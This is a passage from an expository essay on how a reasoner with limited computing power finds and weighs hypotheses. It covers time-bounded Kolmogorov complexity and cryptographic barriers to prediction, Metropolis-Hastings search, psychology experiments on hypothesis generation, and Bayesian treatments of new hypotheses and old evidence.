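The diagonal argument does not rule out a weaker goal, in which the predictor is given the source's time limit $t$ and may run for longer than the source, say $t^3$ steps. A sequence that contradicts this predictor would probably take more than $t$ steps to compute, so it would be outside the class the predictor has to learn. Vovk's predictor achieves something similar for sources that read very little of their program. Goldberg and colleagues ask whether any efficient method can handle every source with a short description, if the method's running time may grow polynomially with the length of that description.

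The answer depends on time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within $t$ steps:

$$K^t(x)=\min\{\,|p| : p\text{ prints }x\text{ within }t\text{ steps}\,\}$$

A computer can find $K^t(x)$ by running every program up to about the length of $x$ for $t$ steps, but this takes exponential time. An efficient estimator would be a randomised algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $t$ and the length $n$ of the string. For every string $x$ and every $t$, it would output a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log n)$ with probability at least 2/3. Nobody knows whether such an estimator exists.

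Hirahara and Nanashima recently proved that it would be enough for prediction. As Goldberg and colleagues state the theorem, the source may be any randomised program of at most $s$ bits that prints $m$ blocks of $n$ bits within $t$ steps. We draw a sequence from the source, choose a position at random, and show the predictor only the blocks before it. If an efficient estimator exists, some randomised predictor has this property for every such source: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distribution of its guesses for the next block is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. (The distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event.) The predictor's running time is polynomial in $n$, $m$, $s$, $t$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, provided that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

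$$m\;\ge\;\frac{n^2 s}{\varepsilon^{6}\,\delta^{5}}$$

The source has to be samplable, meaning that an efficient program can generate data from it. The predictions are accurate on average over the sequences the source generates and the positions within them, so they may be poor on a few sequences or positions. The estimator, by contrast, has to work on every string.

The theorem also requires a lot of data. For a 100-bit source of single bits with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the formula gives $10^{13}$ bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction needs about $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, or 100,000 bits, again ignoring constants. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

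The predictor uses a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's prior, $Q^t(x)$, which is the probability that a universal machine prints $x$ within $t$ steps when its program is chosen by coin tosses. It predicts the next block by sampling a continuation of the past data according to $Q^t$. Earlier methods for this take time exponential in the "computational depth" of the past data $x$, defined as $-\log_2 Q^t(x)-K(x)$. Depth is large when the data have a short description but every program that prints them within $t$ steps is much longer. For some sources, depth is on the order of $s$.

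Hirahara and Nanashima get around this by dividing the past data into stretches. Programs can read the older stretches freely, and the predictor looks for continuations only of the most recent one. If we measure the depth of each stretch with the earlier ones available, the depths add up to little more than the depth of the whole sequence. In a long sequence, a typical stretch therefore has little depth, so sampling is fast. Each division loses some accuracy, so the stretches must also be long enough to spread out the loss.

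### Why cryptography stands in the way

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but secure private-key cryptography depends on them.

Cryptographers can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Suppose our data are a million bits from such a generator, whose seed is 256 bits and whose code is 2,000 bits. Solomonoff induction loses at most about 2,256 bits on the whole sequence, so it predicts nearly all of it with confidence. An efficient predictor loses about a million bits, because if it did noticeably better, we could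 use it to tell the data from coin tosses.

An efficient estimator of $K^t$ would break the generator in the same example. With $t$ large enough to run the generator, its estimate would be not much above 2,256 for the pseudorandom string, but almost always close to a million for a million real coin tosses, because hardly any string of that length has a much shorter program. So if one-way functions exist, there is no such estimator, and no efficient predictor can have the property in Hirahara and Nanashima's theorem.

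According to a theorem stated by Goldberg and colleagues, if infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist, then every efficiently samplable distribution with a sampler of logarithmic computational depth is learnable in polynomial time. An infinitely-often one-way function only has to be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths. "Learnable" means that an algorithm given independent samples can, with high probability, build a new sampler whose outputs have nearly the same distribution. The depth condition applies to the sampler's code and holds with high probability if an efficient random process chose that code, as when a program picks a secret key.

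The two theorems do not establish an equivalence. The first assumes an estimator that works on every string. Such an estimator would exist if every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check) had an efficient algorithm that is right on almost all inputs. As far as anyone knows, that is a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. The second theorem assumes less but covers only independent samples and shallow samplers. Exactly how these assumptions relate to efficient prediction of every simple source is still an open question.

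A reasoner whose data come from a short, fast program may therefore be unable to find that program, despite its simplicity. If the program contains a 256-bit secret key, Levin search would take more than $2^{256}$ steps, and if one-way functions exist, no general method can always avoid such long computations. Most researchers expect that they do, and Goldberg and colleagues call the opposite assumption seemingly implausible. They also point out that the success of machine learning is not evidence against one-way functions, since working systems are not guaranteed to learn every small program. But the hard examples are sources that hide a key, and the theorems do not imply that rainfall or English text is like that.

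Another result by Hirahara and Nanashima needs no assumption about cryptography, because it considers one source at a time. Suppose the data are split into blocks of about $\log n$ symbols, and each block is described by a short, fast program that may consult the earlier blocks. An efficient predictor with any fixed accuracy exists exactly when, on average, the total length of these descriptions is close to the smallest possible for that source, allowing about $\log n$ bits of overhead per block. This condition holds for a source whose next bit depends only on the last few bits, which context trees can handle. It doesn't hold for pseudorandom data, because no short, fast program can compute the next block from the earlier ones, even though they determine it. Even when the condition holds, the proven running time is $n^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is $10^{30}$ steps for $n=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=0.1$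 and a hidden constant of 1.

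## Proposing hypotheses instead of listing them

Levin search can take weeks to find a 40-bit program, and most questions need longer explanations. A reasoner can often avoid most of this work by starting from a partly right hypothesis and changing one part at a time. Suppose a hypothesis consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and each right choice improves the fit whatever the others are. Testing the choices one by one takes 20 comparisons, while testing every combination means checking about a million hypotheses. The one-by-one method works only if partly right hypotheses predict better than wrong ones. If the data come from a pseudorandom generator with a secret key, a key with one wrong bit predicts no better than a random guess, so the reasoner can't tell which bits are right by changing them one at a time.

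### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

The best-known method of this kind is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, whose first version dates from 1953. At each step the reasoner holds one hypothesis, $h$, and proposes another, $h'$. She switches to $h'$ with probability

$$\min\left[1,\ \frac{P(d\mid h')\,P(h')\,Q(h\mid h')}{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)\,Q(h'\mid h)}\right]$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of all the data so far under $h$, and $Q(h'\mid h)$ is the probability of proposing $h'$ while holding $h$. If she doesn't switch, she counts $h$ once more. As long as the proposals can eventually reach every hypothesis, the share of steps she spends at each one approaches its posterior probability.

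*Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) uses an invented table of eight diseases and eight symptoms. A patient can have any combination of the diseases, so there are 256 hypotheses. Suppose the patient has a fever, nausea and fatigue, and the current hypothesis is food poisoning alone. A simple way to propose another hypothesis is to pick one of the eight diseases at random and add it, or remove it if it is already there.

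Suppose the pick is a cold. Food poisoning and a cold together give the three symptoms a probability of 0.191, which is 3.2 times the 0.059 from food poisoning alone. But patients in the table are four times as likely not to have a cold as to have one, so adding the cold cuts the prior to a quarter. The ratio is 3.2 × 1/4, or 0.80, and the reasoner accepts the cold with probability 0.80. If she later proposes removing it, the ratio is 1/0.80, or 1.25, and she always accepts. In the long run she spends 0.80 times as many steps at the combination as at food poisoning alone, which equals the ratio of their posteriors.

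The two $Q$ terms matter when the proposals follow cues in the data. Suppose a fever brings colds to mind, so that the reasoner proposes adding a cold twice as often as removing one. The $Q$ terms then halve the ratio, and she accepts the cold with probability 0.40. She considers colds more often but accepts each proposal less often, so a good cue speeds up the search without changing the posterior.

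The reasoner compares hypotheses by the ratio of their posterior probabilities, so the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels and never has to be computed. With 40 diseases, each present or absent, that denominator would be a sum of over a trillion terms. Each comparison uses all the data, so the search also redoes the past updates. But like Bayes' rule, the search only compares hypotheses with one another, so a just-in-time reasoner still needs a failure alarm to detect when every hypothesis it has considered fits the data poorly.

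### Hypotheses that people think of themselves

People often come close to Bayes' rule when an experimenter lists the hypotheses, but they make systematic errors when they have to think of the hypotheses themselves. Dasgupta and colleagues suspect that people run something like a Metropolis-Hastings search and stop early, which would make their answers depend on where the search started.

In their first experiment, 59 people recruited online imagined a friend naming one object in a scene, such as a pillow, and then had 20 seconds to estimate the probability that the scene also contained, for example, an object starting with A. Some questions mentioned typical examples, such as an armchair or an alarm clock, before adding "or any other object starting with an A". Others mentioned atypical examples, such as an arch or an airplane. All versions asked about the same set of objects, so the answers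 should have been equal, but typical examples raised the estimates and atypical ones lowered them.

A search that stops early would produce both effects. A search that starts from a typical example is certain to include it. If it starts from an improbable one, it accepts almost any proposal, including many that contain no A-object, so it soon leaves the set in question.

| Participants | What changed | Typical examples raised estimates | Atypical examples lowered them |
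|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 seconds per question | yes | yes |
| 180 | the same examples, typical for one scene and atypical for another | no | yes |
| 62 | 5 seconds, with a bonus for speed | yes | yes |
| 69 | three digits to remember | yes | yes |

People with less time or attention should take fewer samples and so show larger effects, but the evidence is mixed. In the third experiment, typical examples had a larger effect on faster answers, but atypical ones did not. In the fourth, the memory task made the effect of atypical examples larger than in the first experiment, but not the effect of typical ones. The model fitted the answers best with 230 samples in the first two experiments, 170 under time pressure and 110 with the memory task. This is the predicted order, but the fitted number of hidden objects in the scene also fell, from 6 to 3 to 2, so the fits do not separate the effect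 of the number of samples from the effect of this other change. Dasgupta and colleagues let the model propose any possibility with equal probability in these experiments, so the results are not evidence that people search by small changes.

HyGene, a model that Thomas, Dougherty and colleagues published in 2008, draws hypotheses from memory. The data cue memories of similar past cases, working memory holds a few of the resulting hypotheses, and the model applies Bayes' rule to them. HyGene can explain why typical examples raise probability estimates, since people may otherwise not recall them. Dasgupta and colleagues object that it cannot explain why atypical examples lower estimates, because in HyGene an extra example can only add probability. They also point out that people can think of combinations they have never encountered, which recall alone cannot provide.

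People also give lower probabilities to hypotheses they thought of themselves than other people give to the same hypotheses when shown them. On the sampling account, people who search for a good hypothesis come across several rivals along the way, while people who start at one reject most proposals and come across few. The account predicts that the difference will disappear when people can see all the alternatives, because even a short search covers a small set. It did disappear in a 1994 experiment by Koehler in which participants could see them all. A later model, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, also applies sampling to choices, confidence and response times.

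### Keeping a hypothesis until it fails

"Win-stay, lose-sample" is the psychological model closest to the just-in-time loop. The learner keeps one hypothesis until an observation conflicts with it, then draws a new one at random from the current posterior. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) tested this on adults and preschoolers by asking them for a new guess after each piece of evidence. In one task, participants had to choose among 16 possible answers about which colours of block made which others light up. In another, red blocks activated a machine on five trials out of six, green blocks on three and blue blocks on one, and participants had to identify the original colour of a block that had lost it. Bonawitz and colleagues found the behaviour of both age groups consistent with their algorithm.

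The second task needs a rule for observations that are surprising but not impossible. In the version that Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, tested, the learner keeps her hypothesis with a probability equal to the one it gave to the latest observation. Suppose many learners guess the block's colour, a third of them choosing each colour, and the machine then activates. The red guessers stay with probability 5/6, the green with 1/2 and the blue with 1/6, so half of all learners stay. The other half draw from the new posterior, which is 5/9 for red, 3/9 for green and 1/9 for blue. The share of learners who now guess red is

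$$\frac13\cdot\frac56+\frac12\cdot\frac59=\frac59$$

This equals the posterior for red, and the same calculation works for the other colours and for later observations. As a group, such learners therefore look perfectly Bayesian, although each holds a single hypothesis and tends to keep it. Vul et al. (2014) report this pattern in several kinds of task, where average judgements match the average of the posterior and individual answers are scattered across it. Experimenters therefore can't use group averages to work out how individuals search, and have to follow each person's guesses over time instead.

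Bramley and colleagues did this with devices made of three or four components. Participants switched components on or off and watched what the others did. After every test, they drew a new set of arrows to show which components they thought caused which. Three components allow 25 causal models and four allow 543. The analysis covered 139 people from an earlier study, 120 people recruited online and 111 students, who did not know how reliable the connections were.

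Their own model takes its name from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The learner holds one causal model and reconsiders a few arrows, one at a time, while relying on the rest. She uses only the results since she last changed her model, then forgets them, so older evidence affects her model only through the arrows she has kept.

Successive guesses were indeed similar. On the four-component devices they differed by 1.7 arrows on average, while fresh draws from the posterior would have differed by 2.9. These participants had to redraw every arrow after each test without seeing their last guess, so laziness does not explain the similarity. When the students predicted the results of their tests, their predictions followed their latest drawing slightly more closely than an average over all models.

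| Model | What the learner does after a test | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-sample | keeps her model unless the result is surprising, then draws a new one using all the data | 102 |
| Neurath's ship | reconsiders a few arrows using recent data | 85 |
| Simple endorsement | draws arrows from what she switched on to whatever then activated | 80 |
| Random edits | changes a few arrows regardless of the data | 70 |
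| Near-exact Bayes | favours the most probable model given all the data | 28 |
| Random guessing | draws any model | 4 |

Neurath's ship fits best overall after a penalty for its extra parameters, but win-stay, lose-sample best fits the largest number of individuals. The number best fit by Neurath's ship may be too low, because when Bramley and colleagues simulated learners who followed it, their analysis often classified these learners as making random edits.

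A little over a quarter of the participants thus behaved roughly as the just-in-time loop prescribes, keeping a hypothesis while it worked and reconsidering everything after a surprise. Even they probably reconsidered much more readily than a learner who waits for a benchmark to lead by 20 to 1. A win-stay, lose-sample learner who correctly believes a coin is fair gives every toss a probability of one half, so she draws a new hypothesis after half of all tosses. The 165 people who fit Neurath's ship or simple endorsement did not wait for a hypothesis to fail, and followers of Neurath's ship could not redo past updates because they had forgotten the data.

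Dasgupta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people generate more hypotheses when they are more uncertain, which fits the loop better. The Metropolis-Hastings rule has a similar tendency, since a reasoner with a poor hypothesis accepts more proposals. But frequent rejections show only that the alternatives she proposes are worse, and there may be a much better hypothesis that she never proposes.

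The answer in these experiments was always one of 16 rules about blocks, a set of arrows between visible components, or an ordinary household object, so participants never had to invent a new kind of hypothesis. The experiments are evidence of how people search a space of hypotheses they can already describe, but the harder part of Sempere's fourth step is finding such a space.

### Language models as proposers

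A language model can propose hypotheses in ordinary words, drawing on far more literature than one person could read. *MOOSE-Copilot* (2026) describes a system that starts from a research question and retrieves "inspirations" from published papers. The language model combines each inspiration with the current hypothesis to form a new hypothesis. Repeating this produces a tree of hypotheses, and the system keeps only the highest-ranked ones at each step.

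*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) uses one program to propose hypotheses and another to test them statistically. The first program starts with plausible hypotheses that differ as much as possible from those already on file. After each test, it refines the hypothesis, for instance by narrowing a definition or dealing with a confounding factor, but it may not bring in unrelated variables.

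Neither system weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule. A ranking gives an order without probabilities, and a significance test doesn't account for how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Without correction for repeated testing, about ten out of 200 false hypotheses would pass at the 5% level. It is still unclear how much a Bayesian step would improve on proposal alone in such systems.

Adding that step means correcting for the language model's habits. If it draws hypotheses independently with probabilities $Q(h)$, each draw should get a weight of

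$$w(h)\propto\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{Q(h)}$$

Suppose the language model proposes hypothesis A 90 times and B 10 times, and A's prior times its fit is twice B's. Weighting every proposal by prior and fit alone would favour A by 18 to 1. Dividing each weight by $Q$ reduces this to the correct 2 to 1. Without the correction, a familiar idea would gain twice, from its prior and from how often the model proposes it.

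The correction does not apply to hypotheses that the language model never proposes. The formula also needs $P(d\mid h)$, and a sentence such as "sleep loss makes people less generous" does not assign a probability to any particular data set. Someone first has to turn it into a statistical model that specifies the effect size and the amount of noise, and two researchers may do this differently.

### Normal science and revolutions

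Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) distinguishes normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework or "paradigm", from revolutions, in which they replace the framework. Sempere suggests in *Just-in-time Bayesianism* that this distinction results from finite computing power. With unlimited computing power, scientists could weigh every framework from the start. In practice, they work out the consequences of the few they have. He says humanity's priors cover only the hypotheses it has had enough computing power to generate. He thinks his theory explains groups that reason together better than it explains individuals.

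Much of Kuhn's account fits a just-in-time reasoner, which keeps its old hypotheses until it has better ones. Scientists in his history tolerate anomalies for a long time, look more widely for alternatives once the anomalies add up to a crisis, and give up a paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

Kuhn noted that Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre in the third century BC, some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Astronomers had the hypothesis available but saw no problem that required it. Sempere could reply that without a sign that their existing hypotheses were failing, they had no reason to spend effort on it. He would have more trouble answering Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Newton's critics thought that a theory of gravity should explain how bodies attract one another across empty space, and his followers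 came to accept his theory without such an explanation. Recomputing past updates requires both hypotheses to assign probabilities to the same data, and more computing power cannot settle which data to include.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of their time supported just as well as the theories they accepted. His examples include Darwin, Galton and Weismann on heredity. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too.

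This supports Sempere's view that the hypotheses people can generate limit what they believe, but it is a serious problem for searching for new hypotheses only after the current ones fail. If the accepted theory fits the evidence as well as the missing one, it has not failed, so nothing prompts a search. The reasoner may rely on the wrong theory for decades and learn of the alternative only when new evidence distinguishes the two. To find it earlier, she would have to put some effort into searching even while her hypotheses predict well.

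A lack of computing power is also only part of the reason scientists miss hypotheses. Dasgupta and colleagues begin with Johannes Kepler, who laboured for years to describe planetary motion with circles and tried several other shapes before the ellipse. Limited computing power kept him from trying every curve, but the ellipse is a simple curve that mathematicians had known since antiquity. Kepler blamed "the spell of common opinion" for his attachment to circles. In Metropolis-Hastings terms, his proposals favoured the wrong curves, and more steps with the same proposals might have helped him only slowly. Sempere points out that other philosophies of science do not explain how people acquire new hypotheses either.

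### Staying too close to the first guess

The result of a search by small changes depends on where the search started, unless it runs for a long time. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then guessed what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw 65 gave higher answers. A sampler shows the same bias if it starts from the number on the wheel, makes small adjustments and stops early.

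In the medical example, lung cancer has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and makes none of the patient's three symptoms more likely. A reasoner whose current hypothesis is food poisoning proposes adding lung cancer on one step in eight and accepts about one in a thousand of those proposals, so she needs around 8,000 steps on average to reach the combination. If the only route to a better explanation passed through it, a short search would almost certainly miss that explanation, and a hill-climber, who accepts only improvements, would never find it. Starting several searches from different places helps, as does proposing an occasional large change, but most large changes are bad and waste a step.

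The current hypothesis can also affect which data the reasoner collects. Suppose component A activates B, and B activates C. A learner who suspects a direct link from A to C should switch A on while holding B off. But she has no reason to hold B off unless she already believes the effect can pass through it. Bramley and colleagues found that participants often skipped this test and drew an extra arrow from A to C. Of the 111 students, 17 mistook the chain for a device with all three connections, and 11 did so when they were given a chain again. More computing would not have corrected this error, because their test results could not clearly distinguish the two models.

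### Hypotheses without worked-out predictions

Someone can propose a hypothesis without knowing what it predicts. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that a reasoner must understand each hypothesis, even those she considers unlikely, well enough to reason as if it were true. This is easy with a biased coin, because a world where the coin is biased looks almost exactly like ours. It is much harder with another person's theory of a complicated subject, and even people who propose rival theories often cannot do this for each other's. The post also warns against updating numerically before anyone has a plausible explanation. In a murder case, for example, detectives may need to know how the killing could have happened before they can say how likely the evidence would be if a given suspect were guilty.

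An incomplete hypothesis can produce an overconfident answer even when it assigns the right probability to each observation. Suppose a medical test comes back negative for 90% of healthy patients and 10% of sick ones. One negative result favours health by 9 to 1. Two would favour it by 81 to 1 if the errors were independent. But if the test always misses the same sick patients and always clears the same healthy ones, the second result adds nothing, and the two together still favour health by 9 to 1. The reasoner therefore has to work out how probable each hypothesis makes the two results together.

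A reasoner who skips this work may also reject a good hypothesis. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, Kepler tried an oval orbit and discarded it, then tried an ellipse seven years later and realised that it was mathematically equivalent to the oval.

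## Giving probabilities to hypotheses that arrive late

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, point out that standard Bayesianism in effect gives any hypothesis outside the original set a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. A reasoner who finds a new hypothesis therefore has to choose a prior for it herself and decide whether the data she has already seen may count as evidence for it.

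Suppose Sempere's reasoner holds "2/3 tails" and "1/3 tails" with equal priors, and the first ten tosses all land tails. His set gave this sequence a probability of about 0.0087, and the uniform benchmark gave it 1/11, or about 0.091. That is ten times as much, so an alarm with a threshold of 10 would send him looking for a new hypothesis now. He adds the benchmark itself, under the name "unknown bias", and gives it a prior of 10%. If he recomputes the past with the larger set, as Sempere prescribes, its posterior is

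$$\frac{0.1\times 0.0909}{0.1\times 0.0909+0.9\times 0.0087}\approx 0.54$$

If he lets only future tosses count, "unknown bias" stays at 10%. His probability for an eleventh tail is then 0.69, compared with 0.80 in the first case, and it takes seven more tails to raise "unknown bias" to 54%.

### Evidence that everyone already knew

The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesians cannot explain how known facts support a new theory. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* quotes his examples. Einstein argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Newton argued from Kepler's laws, and Copernicus from observations going back millennia. But a scientist who already knows the evidence $E$ gives it a probability of 1, whether or not the theory $T$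 is true. Bayes' rule then yields

$$P(T\mid E)=\frac{P(T)\,P(E\mid T)}{P(E)}=\frac{P(T)\times 1}{1}=P(T)$$

The evidence leaves the theory exactly as probable as before, so Mercury's orbit could not have supported Einstein's theory at all.

Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that scientists in this position do learn something new: that the theory implies the old evidence. Einstein had long known about the orbit, but he did not know that his equations predicted it until he did the calculation. Garber's reply requires giving up the assumption that a Bayesian knows all the logical consequences of her beliefs, which no reasoner with limited computing power does anyway. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic, but they object that such solutions assume the reasoner is already considering the theory. They think the more basic problem is how a theory becomes one of the possibilities she considers.

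The reasoner can also avoid Glymour's calculation by recomputing the past. He ignores having seen the ten tails and asks how probable they would have been before anyone tossed the coin. Under "unknown bias", that probability is 1/11. But he also has to say what prior he would have given the hypothesis then, and he may only have thought of it because of the ten tails.

### A place for hypotheses nobody has stated

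Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, gave an early account of how a Bayesian could take in new hypotheses. His 1970 "tempered personalism" is a version of personalism, the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. Scientists divide their belief among the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and the list grows as people propose more. The catch-all hypothesis covers everything else, and Shimony advised against giving it a numerical probability.

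He also asked scientists to be open-minded. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (Lin, 2025) states this as the requirement that, for each competing hypothesis, some possible evidence would raise its posterior above one half. A prior above zero does not guarantee this if probabilities may be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Suppose someone gives "all ravens are black" an infinitesimal prior and divides the rest among hypotheses about which raven will be the first exception, with half for the first raven, a quarter for the second and so on. Each black raven roughly doubles the probability that all ravens are black, but an infinitesimal doubled any finite number of times is still infinitesimal, so it never reaches one half.

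Lin recommends choosing priors by working backward from the posteriors we would find acceptable. If the coin reasoner thinks that "unknown bias" should have a posterior of 10% after ten tails, he can calculate that its prior should have been about 1%. This makes his choice consistent with Bayes' rule, but he still has to justify the 10%.

In 1992, John Earman described how a new theory could get its prior by "shaving off" some of the catch-all hypothesis's probability. He was not satisfied with the idea, partly because each new theory leaves less probability in the catch-all, so later theories might get priors too low to have a chance.

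### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turned these ideas into explicit rules. Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of the dishes carry it if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of $10^{-10}$ on the first hypothesis and $3.2\times10^{-4}$ on the second. This favors the second hypothesis by more than three million to one, so she is now almost certain that the kitchen is dirty. But the result was very improbable even for a dirty kitchen, so she thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips themselves are contaminated and always turn positive.

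The "vocal" version of open-minded Bayesianism includes the catch-all in every calculation, with an unspecified prior $\tau$ and an unspecified probability $c(x)$ for the data. The posterior of a stated hypothesis is

$$\frac{(1-\tau)\,w_i\,\mu_i(x)}{(1-\tau)\,\xi(x)+\tau\,c(x)}$$

where $w_i$ is its prior assuming that one of the stated hypotheses is true. Nobody can turn this into a number, but the unknown terms cancel when the inspector compares two stated hypotheses. When she states a new one, she takes its prior out of $\tau$ and compares it with the others in the same way. With equal priors, the five positive tests make contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

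The "silent" version leaves out the catch-all and makes all its probabilities conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true. When a new hypothesis arrives, the reasoner gives it a posterior $p$ of her choice and multiplies every old posterior by $1-p$. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that this gives her too much freedom, because she can choose $p$ without taking the old evidence into account.

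They recommend a hybrid, in which the reasoner stays silent about the catch-all until a new hypothesis turns up. She then takes a prior $p$ out of $\tau$ and recomputes the past. Among the stated hypotheses, the newcomer's prior is

$$\frac{p}{1-\tau+p}$$

If the coin reasoner kept half of his probability for the catch-all, he could move a probability of 1/18 from it to "unknown bias". "Unknown bias" would then have 10% of the probability shared among the stated hypotheses, and ten tails would raise this to 54%. Sempere's loop prescribes much the same steps, but without reserving probability for a catch-all.

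None of these rules determines how confident a reasoner should be that the truth is among the stated hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this as a drawback of open-mindedness. A reasoner's probabilities can also change without new data. When the coin reasoner adds "unknown bias" and recomputes his probabilities from the past tosses, his probability for an eleventh tail jumps from 0.67 to 0.80 between two tosses. Colin Howson, a Bayesian philosopher, answered the charge of inconsistency over time with "so what?" He regarded Bayesian theory as covering only the step from before a test to after it.

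### Keeping the old ratios

All three versions leave the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. After ten tails, "2/3 tails" is 1,024 times as probable as "1/3 tails", however much probability the new hypothesis gets. Economists call this rule reverse Bayesianism, after Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010). It reverses ordinary updating by reducing the probability of every old hypothesis by the same fraction when new ones appear.

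They derive it from assumptions about choice. Each state of the world assigns a consequence to every possible act. With two acts and two consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. One of their examples is syphilis, a consequence of sex that Europeans had not considered before the voyages to the New World. They assume that people choose rationally at each level of awareness and that discoveries do not change how people rank gambles with known odds. Under their assumptions about how preferences carry over after a discovery, the old states must keep their relative probabilities.

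The rule does not determine how much probability the new states get. It allows "unknown bias" to have either 54% or 10%, since both preserve the ratio between the old hypotheses.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that keeping the ratios is a general requirement of rationality. They distinguish refinement, which splits old possibilities into finer ones, from expansion, which adds possibilities that the old list left out. In their example, someone wonders whether tonight's film at the local cinema is in French or German and whether it is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that it could also be a drama. Suppose she thought German twice as probable as French, gives dramas a probability of 40%, and knows that this cinema's dramas are always French. German now has a probability of 40% and French 60%, so the ratio of German to French has changed from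 2:1 to 2:3. This change is reasonable because German is still twice as probable as French if the film is a thriller or a comedy, and all the probability she gives to dramas goes to French.

The same thing happens with the food inspector. Before she thought of contaminated strips, she considered a 20% infection rate over three million times as probable as a 1% rate. If the strips are contaminated, the tests give no information about the kitchen, so with equal priors for the two rates she should now find them almost equally probable. Wenmackers and Romeijn can keep the old probability ratios because their old hypotheses include the assumption that the strips work. The ratio of "this kitchen is dirty and the strips work" to "this kitchen is clean and the strips work" stays the same, even though the ratio of "this kitchen is dirty" to "this kitchen is clean" changes.

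Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule within models where every new possibility excludes all the old ones, as in Karni and Vierø's expansions. They object more generally that a discovery can change how a person understands her old propositions, so there may be no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. A just-in-time reasoner can safely apply the rule to its hypotheses if each one assigns a probability to every observation and adding another does not change those probabilities, but it can't safely apply the rule to everyday statements that several hypotheses share.

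### Hypotheses made to fit the data

Suppose that instead of "unknown bias" the coin reasoner adds a hypothesis that simply lists the ten results: ten tails for certain, and a fair coin after that. It gives the data a probability of 1. With a prior of 10%, recomputing the past raises it to

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.0087}\approx 0.93$$

Seeing ten tails in a row has lowered the reasoner's probability of tails on the next flip from 0.67 to 0.51.

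The calculation follows Bayes' rule, but the prior is wrong. If the tosses had come out differently, he would have written a different list and given that one 10%. Whatever the ten results were, the list matching them would have reached at least 93%, so the tosses did not test the list he wrote. They did test "unknown bias", since five tails and five heads would have lowered its probability from 10% to 6.9%.

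There are 1,024 possible lists of ten results. The policy of writing down whatever happens gives each of them a probability of 1, for a total of 1,024, whereas the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. If he shares the 10% equally among all the lists before the first toss, each gets about 0.01%, and the list of ten tails ends up at

$$\frac{0.1/1024}{0.1/1024+0.9\times 0.0087}\approx 0.012$$

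or 1.2%. A fair coin with a prior of 10% would do exactly as well, because it also gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. Listing the results has gained him nothing.

Hypotheses can be more or less tailored to the data, and the same calculation measures how much. Suppose he looks at the results and picks the bias that fits them best, which after ten tails is "always tails". This also gives the data a probability of 1. But if we take each of the 1,024 possible sequences and add up the probabilities that each one's own best-fitting bias gives it, the total is only 4.66. Dividing by 4.66 instead of 1,024 leaves "always tails" with a probability of 73%.

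| Hypothesis added after ten tails, with a prior of 10% | Past recomputed | Past recomputed, allowing for the choice | Only future data counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias | 54% | 54% | 10% |
| Always tails, picked as the best fit | 93% | 73% | 10% |
| List of the ten results | 93% | 1.2% | 10% |

"Unknown bias" needs no allowance here because the reasoner was already using it as his benchmark before the first toss. If he had invented it afterwards, he would have to ask which other hypotheses he might have invented. This is often hard, since a scientist can rarely say which theories she would have proposed if her experiments had turned out differently.

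Old evidence can therefore support a new hypothesis to the extent that the evidence did not guide the choice of the hypothesis or its prior. When it did, the reasoner counts the same data twice, once in choosing the hypothesis or prior and again in confirming the hypothesis.

### When new hypotheses never stop coming

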